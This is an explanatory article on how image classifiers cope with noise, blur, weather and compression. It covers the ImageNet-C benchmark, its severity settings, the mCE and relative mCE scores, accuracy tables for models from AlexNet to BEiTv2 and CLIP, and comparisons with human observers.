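# Robustness of image classifiers to common corruptions: accuracy by severity level and the effect of fine-tuning

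## Common corruptions, severity levels and how robustness is scored

Robustness to common corruptions is an image classifier's ability to label photographs correctly when they are noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "ambulance". Its top-1 error is the share of test images for which its top-ranked label is wrong, and its accuracy is 100% minus that error. A common corruption is a change to an image that can arise in ordinary use and is not designed to fool a particular model.

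Nearly all the classifiers in this field are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. A convolutional network passes small filters over the image, detecting edges and textures in its early layers and larger shapes in its later ones. Two convolutional networks appear very often in this field, AlexNet (2012) and the much more accurate ResNet-50 (2015). A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them using a mechanism called attention. Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long first round of training on a large general collection of images. Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model, either on corrupted images or on a new task.

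The usual dataset is ImageNet. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that it has 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, which are used for testing. They fall into 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Researchers had tested networks on blurred and noisy images for some years, mostly with distortions they chose themselves. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced a standard set in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, partly to stop people from picking distortions that suited their method. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruption types to every ImageNet validation image at five severity levels, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). This produces 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Each corrupted image has a clean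 version with the same label, so any gap between a model's error on clean and corrupted images comes from the corruption alone.

The table groups the 15 corruption types into four families and gives the everyday cause or effect that each type imitates. The last column shows AlexNet's error averaged over the five severity levels, which is needed for the scoring described below.

| Family | Type | What it imitates | AlexNet error |
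|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian | Sensor noise in low light | 88.6% |
| Noise | Shot | Random arrival of light particles | 89.4% |
| Noise | Impulse | Bit errors that leave stray coloured dots | 92.3% |
| Blur | Defocus | A lens out of focus | 82.0% |
| Blur | Glass | A view through frosted glass | 82.6% |
| Blur | Motion | A fast-moving camera | 78.6% |
| Blur | Zoom | A camera rushing towards the object | 79.8% |
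| Weather | Snow | Falling snow | 86.7% |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on the lens | 82.7% |
| Weather | Fog | Fog over the scene | 81.9% |
| Weather | Brightness | Stronger daylight | 56.5% |
| Digital | Contrast | Flat lighting | 85.3% |
| Digital | Elastic | Stretching of small regions | 64.6% |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution picture | 71.8% |
| Digital | JPEG | Heavy file compression | 60.7% |

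The families are a convenience, and papers don't always divide them the same way. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists brightness under digital changes, so two papers' "weather" averages may cover different types. Real fog also varies between pictures at the same thickness. Hendrycks and Dietterich imitated this variation where they could, giving each foggy image its own randomly generated cloud.

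The benchmark also includes four extra corruption types, one per family, for tuning a method before the final test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. The 15 main types are meant to stay unseen until that test, because the benchmark measures robustness to corruptions that weren't used in training or tuning. Using them earlier would make a model look more robust than it is.

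In an earlier draft, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they discourage it and ask researchers who do it to say so clearly. They allow training with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring of the images.

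Training alterations can be hard to keep separate from the test corruptions. In *AugMix*, a method that trains on randomly altered images, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) left out the contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness operations because they overlapped with the test. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained on Gaussian noise, which is also in the test, and put the affected accuracies in brackets. They also note that one operation AugMix kept, which reduces the number of colour shades, produces images that look somewhat like JPEG-compressed ones.

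### What a severity level is in numbers

A severity level is an index into a short list of settings. In the simplest case, Gaussian noise, the program adds a random number to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and clips the results to that range. The level sets the standard deviation, or typical size, of those random numbers. It is 0.08 at level 1 and 0.38 at level 5, or about 20 and 97 on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files. The standard deviation grows by a factor of roughly 1.5 from each level to the next.

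Defocus blur replaces each pixel with an average over a disc around it. The radius grows from 3 pixels at level 1 to 10 at level 5, so the average covers about 30 pixels at level 1 and more than 300 at level 5, in an image usually 224 pixels wide. JPEG severity is set by the quality number used in photo software, where 100 is best and lower numbers mean stronger compression. ImageNet-C lowers it from 25 at level 1 to 7 at level 5.

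*Spiking Neural Networks for Frame-based and Event-based Single Object Localization* (2022) lists several of these settings. The full set is in the source code of YAMLE, a software package that adapts the original ImageNet-C programs. The code also includes the settings for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the versions built on the CIFAR datasets of 32×32-pixel images in 10 and 100 classes.

| Setting | Dataset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
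|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation | ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| | CIFAR-C | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Impulse noise, share of values replaced | ImageNet-C | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| | CIFAR-C | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Defocus blur, disc radius in pixels | ImageNet-C | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| JPEG quality | ImageNet-C | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
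| | CIFAR-C | 80 | 65 | 58 | 50 | 40 |
| Share of contrast kept | ImageNet-C | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| | CIFAR-C | 75% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 15% |

The same severity level can mean very different amounts of corruption on different datasets. Level 5 Gaussian noise on CIFAR (0.10) is weaker than level 2 on ImageNet-C (0.12), and the harshest JPEG setting on CIFAR is milder than the mildest on ImageNet-C. Milder settings are reasonable for CIFAR because its small images have fewer pixels to lose, but accuracy at severity 5 is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset. Hendrycks and Dietterich also reported in their 2018 draft that results on 32-pixel images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

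Severity levels are not comparable across corruption types. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) applied ImageNet-C-style corruptions to a set of everyday photographs. They measured how far each level moved the image from its clean original, using a measure of pixel differences, a measure of structural change and a measure learned from human judgements of similarity. The levels were unevenly spaced, and for some corruptions the measured distortion did not consistently increase from level to level.

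The code shows how that can happen. Under elastic transformation, the random shift of the image's reference points reaches a fifth of the image width at level 2 but only 2% at level 3, where fine local wobbling takes over. Level 3 is therefore a different kind of distortion, and it is hard to call it simply a stronger version of level 2. Becker and colleagues also note that their measures describe distortion and do not predict how hard an image is to classify. A severity level is best treated as a rank within one corruption type on one dataset. It is useful for comparing two models on the same images, but it is a poor basis for claims across corruption types, such as that fog is harmless at level 3 while noise is very damaging.

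### Average case and worst case

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a model's average accuracy over a set of corruptions. In symbols, for a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and a corruption $c$ drawn from the set $C$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big]$$

They contrast this with adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst case. It is measured as the model's accuracy under the small pixel change $\delta$ that reduces that accuracy most, $\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$, where $b$ caps the size of the change. Adversarial changes are tailored to a particular model and are often too small for a person to notice, whereas the corruptions in ImageNet-C are the same for every model, and level 5 noise is plainly visible. A model can do well on one kind of test and poorly on the other.

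The average in the definition is meant to weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but ImageNet-C weights all 15 types equally. It seems unlikely that frosted glass spoils as many real photographs as JPEG compression does, so an ImageNet-C average measures performance on a fixed, varied set of corruptions, not how often a model will fail in use.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

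Some corruptions are harder than others, and a plain average would let the hard ones dominate. To adjust for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's error on the same corruption. Write $E_f(c,s)$ for the top-1 error of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E_A(c,s)$ for AlexNet's. With both sums running over the five levels, the corruption error is

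$$\mathrm{CE}_f(c)=\frac{\sum_{s}E_f(c,s)}{\sum_{s}E_A(c,s)}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. A score of 100% means the classifier is as bad as AlexNet, and lower is better.

The relative version first subtracts each model's clean error, so that it compares the rise in error instead of the error itself:

$$\text{Relative CE}_f(c)=\frac{\sum_{s}\big(E_f(c,s)-E_f(\text{clean})\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E_A(c,s)-E_A(\text{clean})\big)}$$

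Its average over the 15 types is the relative mCE. The original paper leaves out the inner brackets, but Wang and colleagues include them. They are needed because the published ResNet-50 figures can be reproduced only by subtracting the clean error at all five levels.

Here is an example with invented errors for one corruption (only AlexNet's clean error is real).

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
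|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 20% | 25% | 35% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 270 |
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 395 |

The corruption error is 270 / 395 = 68.4%. The relative score subtracts each model's clean error, 20 for the model and 43.5 for AlexNet, at each of the five severity levels, which gives (270 − 5 × 20) / (395 − 5 × 43.5) = 170 / 177.5 = 95.8%.

The model looks about a third better than AlexNet by corruption error, but hardly better by the relative score. Both scores are correct, but corruption error includes the model's lead on clean images, which the relative score subtracts. The model is 23.5 points ahead on clean images and 25 points ahead on average on corrupted ones (54% error against 79%), so almost all of its lead exists without corruption. Corruption raises the model's error by 34 points and AlexNet's by 35.5.

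The ordinary corruption error is more useful for choosing a classifier for a foggy harbour, because it is closer to how often the classifier will be wrong there. To test whether a training method reduces the accuracy a model loses when images are corrupted, the relative score is the better measure.

However, the relative score can penalize a model for having a low clean error. A model cannot do much worse than guessing, and AlexNet starts closer to that limit. Its error can rise by at most about 56 points from its clean value, while the invented model's can rise by 80. At a severity where both are reduced to guessing, the invented model would get a relative score of about 142%, purely because its clean error was lower. A classifier that guesses on every image, clean or corrupted, would get a perfect 0% because its error does not rise.

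ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0%, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from such figures that robustness had barely changed since AlexNet. Some of this apparent lack of progress may come from the limit. A relative score should be reported with the clean error.

Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives some corruptions more weight than others. AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of the brightness images and 92.3% of the impulse noise images, so one extra point of error on brightness raises the mCE about 1.6 times as much as one extra point on impulse noise. The mCE can exceed 100%, and random guessing would score roughly 129% with the AlexNet errors in the first table.

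### Two quantities called "mCE"

Many papers use "mCE" to mean the plain average error, without dividing by AlexNet's error. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow for this in the original paper, remarking that any baseline will do, even an imaginary classifier that is always wrong. That classifier's error is 100%, so dividing by it leaves the plain average unchanged.

A model's AlexNet-normalised mCE can be much higher than its plain error. ResNet-50 has a normalised mCE of 76.7%. Rusak and colleagues report accuracy instead, and give the same architecture an average of 39.2% on ImageNet-C, which is a plain error of about 61%. The two results are consistent, since multiplying ResNet-50's 15 published corruption errors by AlexNet's errors and averaging also gives 61%. But a reader who took both figures for the same measure would wrongly infer an improvement of almost 16 points.

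On the CIFAR versions the plain average is normal. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the two apart by calling it "unnormalized corruption error" there and saving "mCE" for ImageNet-C. Others are less careful:

- *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) uses "mCE" for the plain quantity on CIFAR-10-C and for the AlexNet-normalised one on ImageNet-C.
- *MoireDB* (2025) describes mCE as an average over the 15 types and mentions no normalisation.
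- *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) states openly that its baseline is 100% error, and it averages over 19 types because it counts the four extra ones.
- *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) carries the formula over to models that answer questions about images, with 49 corruption types, three severities and a reference baseline of its own.

*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) has the best solution, which is to print the plain average and the normalised score side by side.

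Even properly normalised scores may not be comparable, because the test images can differ. ImageNet-C comes as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that these files are significantly harder for models than the same corruptions computed on the fly. CIFAR-10-C has no such compression. The benchmark's maintainers strongly prefer the stored files because everyone then tests on identical images, according to their instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*. They also note that another group's ResNet-50 baseline scored 80.6%, against the usual 76.7%. That difference of about four points is as large as the gain from some published methods, so the safest comparison is between a method and the baseline in the same paper.

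All of these scores first sum the error over the five severity levels. A model that got 54% of the images wrong at every level would therefore have the same corruption error, 68.4%, as the invented model above, whose error rises from 25% to 90%. Some papers avoid the five-level sum by using only some of the levels. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* tests only at level 5, following earlier work on adapting models during use. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5, on the grounds that the corruption often hides the object completely.

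## How accuracy falls from severity 1 to severity 5

The simplest way to study corruption robustness is to test a trained model on ImageNet-C without changing it. All the models below were tested this way, and none had been trained on the benchmark's corruptions to raise its score.

### The 2019 comparison

Hendrycks and Dietterich ran the first such comparison on networks trained only on clean ImageNet photographs. VGG and SqueezeNet are older convolutional networks. DenseNet and ResNeXt are similar to ResNet but combine more features from different layers or parallel paths.

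| Model | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 117.9% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 123.3% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
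| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

The mCE fell by almost a quarter from AlexNet to ResNet-50, while the relative mCE rose slightly. ResNet-50's accuracy lead over AlexNet was no larger on corrupted images (about 18 points, 39% against 21%) than on clean ones (19.6 points).

ResNet-50 kept about 51% of its clean accuracy under corruption and AlexNet kept 37%. ResNet-50 therefore looks more robust if the loss is measured as a proportion of clean accuracy, but slightly less robust if it is measured in percentage points.

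The results in the lower rows are harder to explain by clean accuracy. DenseNet-121 made more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones. Larger versions of DenseNet and ResNeXt did even better, and Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that extra capacity and redundancy helped these models handle corrupted inputs.

### Accuracy at each severity level

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report the share of clean accuracy that each of 36 models loses at each severity level. For each level, they used a random sample of 100,000 corrupted images drawn from the 15 main corruption types and the four extra ones. The figures below are accuracies, calculated by multiplying the share each model keeps by its clean accuracy.

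ViT-B/16 is a medium-sized vision transformer, and ViT-L/16 is a large one. BEiTv2-B is a medium-sized transformer that was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The two CLIP models were trained on about two billion captioned images from the web. They had no further training on ImageNet and classified each picture by matching it to the closest class name.

| Model | Parameters | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
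|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 80.0% | 66.9% | 58.5% | 50.5% | 39.3% | 27.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 88 million | 80.3% | 74.6% | 68.7% | 63.6% | 53.8% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 85.0% | 78.5% | 73.9% | 70.0% | 62.2% | 49.9% |
| BEiTv2-B | 86 million | 86.2% | 80.5% | 76.5% | 73.7% | 68.4% | 59.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 74.0% | 65.0% | 57.4% | 51.2% | 42.0% | 31.3% |
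| CLIP EVA02-L/14 | 428 million | 77.4% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 67.2% | 62.4% | 54.5% |

Five of the six models lose the most accuracy between severity 4 and severity 5. ViT-B/16 loses 13.7 points there, more than twice its loss between clean images and severity 1. The exception is ResNet-50, which loses the most between clean images and severity 1, where even mild corruption lowers its accuracy by 13.1 points. Its next largest loss is 11.6 points, between severity 4 and severity 5.

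All six models lose the least accuracy between levels 2 and 3. Such different networks probably share this small drop, and the steep final one, because of the benchmark's settings. For example, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise rises by 0.06 from level 2 to level 3 but by 0.12 from level 4 to level 5. Part of the steep final drop is therefore probably due to a larger increase in the corruption.

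ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 have almost equal accuracy on clean images, but ViT-B/16 is 8 points ahead at severity 1 and 14.5 points ahead at severity 4. The gap can't be attributed to architecture alone, because ViT-B/16 has over three times as many parameters and was trained on about 14 million images, compared with 1.2 million for ResNet-50.

The ranking of some models changes as severity increases. ResNet-50 beats the smaller CLIP model by 6 points on clean images and is still ahead at severity 2, but it is behind from severity 3 onwards. Their averages over the five levels are nearly the same, at 48.6% and 49.4%. ViT-L/16 is well ahead of the larger CLIP model on mild corruption, level with it at severity 4 and almost 5 points behind at severity 5. The better choice in each pair therefore depends on how corrupted the images will be, which can't be seen from a five-level average.

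### Differences between corruption types

Averaging over corruption types hides even larger differences between them. The table below gives the original 2019 ResNet-50's accuracy by corruption type, easiest first. Each accuracy is an average over the five severity levels, calculated from the model's published corruption errors and AlexNet's error on each type.

| Corruption | Accuracy | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
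|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 68% | 57% | 62% |
| JPEG | 53% | 77% | 132% |
| Fog | 46% | 66% | 79% |
| Elastic | 45% | 85% | 146% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 77% | 111% |
| Contrast | 39% | 71% | 89% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 78% | 107% |
| Defocus blur | 38% | 75% | 97% |
| Frost | 38% | 75% | 97% |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 80% | 110% |
| Snow | 32% | 78% | 101% |
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 80% | 104% |
| Shot noise | 27% | 82% | 107% |
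| Glass blur | 26% | 89% | 126% |
| Impulse noise | 23% | 83% | 107% |

ResNet-50's accuracy averages 39% overall and ranges from 23% to 68% across corruption types. The scores that use AlexNet as a baseline don't rank the corruptions by difficulty. Glass blur has the highest corruption error, but ResNet-50 gets more images wrong under impulse noise. JPEG compression is the second-easiest type by accuracy but has the second-worst relative corruption error, because it raises ResNet-50's error by 23 points and AlexNet's by only 17.

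The same figures show that a given severity level, such as 3, is not equally hard across corruption types. For ResNet-50, the harshest brightness setting is easier than typical impulse noise. Even if the model's entire accuracy loss on brightness came at level 5, its accuracy there would be about 35%, well above its 23% average across all severity levels of impulse noise.

Accuracy can also differ widely between corruptions in the same family. ResNet-50 averages 39% under motion blur but 26% under glass blur. If a camera's pictures mostly have one kind of corruption, the accuracy for that kind is a better guide than the benchmark average.

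### Model size, training data and architecture

Comparing published models can show which ones are more robust to corruption, but it is weak evidence about why, because few of them differ in only one respect. Larger models are usually trained on more data, and newer architectures usually come with newer training methods.

The mCE reported for ResNet-50 varies widely between studies. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.7% in 2019. Wang and colleagues tested newer weights for the same architecture and measured 68.0%, with clean accuracy up from 76.1% to 80.1%. In their tests, ResNet-50 did better than ResNeXt-50 (69.8%) and DenseNet-121 (72.1%), both of which had beaten it in 2019. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari, 2026) starts from an unusually weak ResNet-50, with a reported mCE of 89.1%.

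**Size.** Zimmerli and colleagues tried to separate the effect of size from that of data by fitting one formula to their 36 models:

$$L = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} D - 12.53\,\log_{10} N$$

Here $D$ is the number of training images and $N$ is the number of parameters. $L$ is the percentage of its correct answers that a model loses, averaged over six kinds of test, including ImageNet-C, images with masks drawn over them, and artistic renditions of objects.

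According to the formula, a model ten times larger loses 12.5 fewer points of accuracy, while ten times more data reduces the loss by only half a point. When data was fitted on its own, the same increase appeared to reduce the loss by 3.2 points. Most of that effect disappears once model size is included, because the larger models tended to have the larger datasets (a correlation of 0.59). I expect the exact coefficients to shift with a different set of models, since the formula doesn't include architecture or data quality.

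Wang and colleagues found that, among networks trained only on ImageNet, the mCE fell steadily up to about 100 million parameters and hardly at all after that. For MaxViT, a family of transformers with some convolutional layers, it fell only from 46.5% to 46.0% when the model grew from 119 to 212 million parameters.

They draw a similar conclusion about models with larger pre-training datasets, but their results fit it less well. BEiTv2 improved from 37.5% to 28.6% when it grew from 87 to 304 million parameters. A plain vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger ImageNet collection of about 14 million images, improved from 61.8% to 39.7% over the same range. These are large gains, although the bigger models cost much more to train and run.

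The closest thing to a controlled test of training data is a pair of BEiTv2-B models in the study by Zimmerli and colleagues. Both had the same kind of pre-training on ImageNet, but one was then fine-tuned on ImageNet alone and the other on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet. The additional images raised clean accuracy by only 0.7 points, from 85.5% to 86.2%, but raised accuracy at severity 5 by almost 5 points, from 54.5% to 59.4%.

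Pre-training on more images doesn't always lower mCE, however. Wang and colleagues tested two ViT-L/14 models, both pre-trained on captioned web images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The model pre-trained on the 400 million images collected for the original CLIP had an mCE of 38.7%, while the one pre-trained on LAION-2B, a public collection about five times as large, had an mCE of 48.3%. Their clean accuracies differed by only 1.3 points.

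Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar pattern in the CLIP models they tested. For one L/14 model, increasing the training data from 400 million to 2.5 billion images raised accuracy at severity 5 from 35.0% to 40.4%. Another L/14 model, trained on 2 billion images filtered for quality, reached 46.1%. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection matters more than volume. That seems plausible, but the web datasets differ in their sources and captions as well as in quality, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of filtering.

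Wang and colleagues' results include four models with 87 to 89 million parameters, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and Swin is a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy on ImageNet-C | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0% | 51.4% | 61.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5% | 63.2% | 47.1% |
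| Swin-B | 84.7% | 65.0% | 44.7% |
| BEiTv2-B | 86.1% | 70.8% | 37.5% |

The mCE varies by 24 points even among models with roughly the same size and pre-training images. The best and worst models in the table are both fairly standard vision transformers that differ mainly in how they were trained. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, easily beats the plain ViT-B/16 and comes close to Swin-B, so transformers are not always more robust than convolutional networks.

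There is better evidence that architecture makes some difference. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) converted some of the convolutional layers in trained ResNets into attention layers. A converted 101-layer network matched or beat an ordinary 200-layer one on ImageNet-C and two other robustness tests, despite lower clean accuracy. The improvement grew almost linearly with severity.

*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared CLIP models that OpenAI had trained on the same data but that differ in size. In one application, the ResNet-50 model had 1.65 times the corruption error of the large ViT-L/14, and the medium-sized ViT-B/16 had 1.23 times. Across the applications, ViT-B/16's error ranged from 0.98 to 1.38 times that of ViT-L/14, so the largest model did not always have the lower error.

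### Recent large models

The best models have improved much since 2019. The large BEiTv2 model in Wang and colleagues' survey averages 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 87.4% on clean images. It is more accurate on corrupted images than the original ResNet-50 was on clean ones. Its relative mCE is 29.7%, so its gain goes far beyond better clean accuracy.

*DINOv3* (2025) presents a model trained on images without labels or captions and compares it with others, including SigLIP 2 and PE, two recent models trained on captioned web images. The researchers trained a classifier on ImageNet for each model and then tested it on other datasets. DINOv3 had the best robustness on ImageNet-C, but PE remained slightly ahead on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, two sets of deliberately difficult photographs. The ranking on corruptions therefore doesn't hold for every kind of hard image.

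A model that is accurate on corrupted images can still have unreliable confidence scores. Wang and colleagues measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. VOLO-D5, a large transformer, had an mCE of 42.9%, one of the lowest among the models trained only on ImageNet, but its calibration error on ImageNet-C was 2.3 times AlexNet's. Someone who used its confidence to decide which foggy images needed a human check could be badly misled.

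Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, show a similar problem. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them on 849 multiple-choice questions, with 19 corruption types at five severity levels. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' answer probabilities less reliable. The models gave some correct answers lower probabilities and some wrong answers higher ones.

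Sui and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which three small models changed their answers as the corruption varied. Some wrong answers to such unstable questions will become right by luck, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that noise or blur helps. These gains may be rarer on an ordinary set of questions.

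## Comparisons with human observers

A strong enough corruption destroys the information in a picture, and then no classifier can do better than guess. Accuracy alone can't show whether a model failed for that reason or missed information that was still there. Comparing models with people helps to separate the two cases, because if people can still recognise a dog in a noisy photograph, the photograph contains enough information to identify it.

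An image that nobody recognises may still contain usable information. In both of the main laboratory studies below, networks trained on a particular distortion did better on it than people. Human accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy that is possible.

### The laboratory method

The usual design comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). A participant in a dark room looks at a small square, then sees a picture for 200 milliseconds. A patch of random noise, called a mask, then replaces the picture for another 200 milliseconds. The participant then has 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

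The short viewing time and the mask were meant to make the comparison fair. They limit the signals that the brain sends back from later visual areas to earlier ones, because the networks processed each image in a single forward pass. The 16 categories were used because ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds and most people would just say "dog". For the networks, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes in each category and took the category with the highest total as the answer.

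Most distortions had seven or eight levels, from an intact picture to a very weak signal. For uniform noise, the researchers converted each picture to greyscale, reduced its contrast to 30% and added a random number between −*w* and *w* to each pixel. They raised *w* from 0 to 0.9, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Testing people and networks at each level gives a curve of accuracy against signal strength for both.

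### Twelve distortions in 2018

Geirhos and colleagues collected 82,880 human answers on twelve distortions, with three to six people in each experiment. They compared these answers with those of the networks ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Result | Distortions |
|---|---|
| People and networks about equal | Greyscale; inverted colours |
| People slightly ahead | Low contrast; phase noise and power equalisation, which alter the wave patterns that make up a picture |
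| People further ahead | Uniform noise; low-pass filtering (blur); high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail; rotation; three "eidolon" distortions, which scramble shapes |

Only the contrast, noise and blur experiments closely resemble corruptions in ImageNet-C. People were ahead on all three, though only narrowly on contrast.

The wrong answers also differed. Geirhos and colleagues measured how evenly each observer used the 16 categories, using the entropy of the answers:

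$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{16}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers naming category $k$. Every category had the same number of pictures, so an observer who favoured no category would score close to the maximum of 4 bits. One who always gave the same answer would score 0. A hypothetical observer who answered "bottle" 90% of the time and spread the rest evenly over the other categories would score about 0.86 bits.

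People's answers stayed spread almost evenly over the categories as the signal weakened, while all three networks increasingly favoured a few. ResNet-152 classified almost every image with strong uniform noise as a bottle, and under phase noise it mostly answered "dog" or "bird". Because the favoured categories changed with the distortion, the frequency of categories in the training data alone can't explain the networks' bias.

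Entropy does not measure whether the answers are right, since random clicking would also score about 4 bits. It has to be read together with accuracy. The researchers calculated entropy for each person separately before averaging. Pooling the answers could have hidden individual biases, because one person's preference for cats might cancel another's for boats.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the networks looked biased only because they always gave their top-ranked answer. They had a ResNet-50 draw its answers at random from its own probabilities, which they flattened until the answers were as evenly spread as people's. At a noise width of 0.1, this cut the network's accuracy to below 10%, while people got 75% right. Choosing answers less strictly would therefore not have made the network behave like a person.

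The networks' confidence was also an unreliable sign of error. Their uncertainty generally rose as the distortion increased, but under uniform noise and the eidolon distortions, all three became more certain again at some of the higher levels.

### The accuracy gap narrows

Later models overtook people on many of these distortions. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers across 17 sets of images. The best models beat people on 12 of the sets, including uniform noise and low contrast. People remained ahead on blur, sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

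Larger training sets made the biggest difference. A large vision transformer trained on 14 million images beat the human average across the 17 sets, and Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million, beat it by a wide margin. These results raised the question of whether such models had learned to handle unfamiliar distortions or whether their training images had already included them.

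### LAION-C

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to build a test that would be unfamiliar even to models trained on web images. LAION is a family of very large public collections of captioned web images. The researchers designed six artificial distortions and applied them to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. Each distortion has five intensity levels, which they calibrated so that at the top level either people or a medium-sized vision transformer could only guess.

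Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers in the laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in the earlier experiments, and could earn bonuses for high accuracy. The researchers also tested 58 vision models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels. The last column gives the highest accuracy for each distortion among the 18 models with published scores.

| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model |
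|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the picture from small photographs of similar colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares lighter and darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
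| Stickers | Covers the picture with pieces of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The best single model, EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, averaged 67.5%. The average person scored 47.0% and the best observers 55.2%. The 55.2% figure seems to combine different people, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions. ResNet-50 scored 19.9%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

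The overall lead depends heavily on the choice of distortions. EVA02, a related model, averages 63.3% on the first three in the table, compared with 64.0% for the best human observers. On the other three, EVA02 averages 70.2% and the best observers average 46.5%.

At the highest severity level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suggest that some models correctly identify the category from the visible background rather than from the object.

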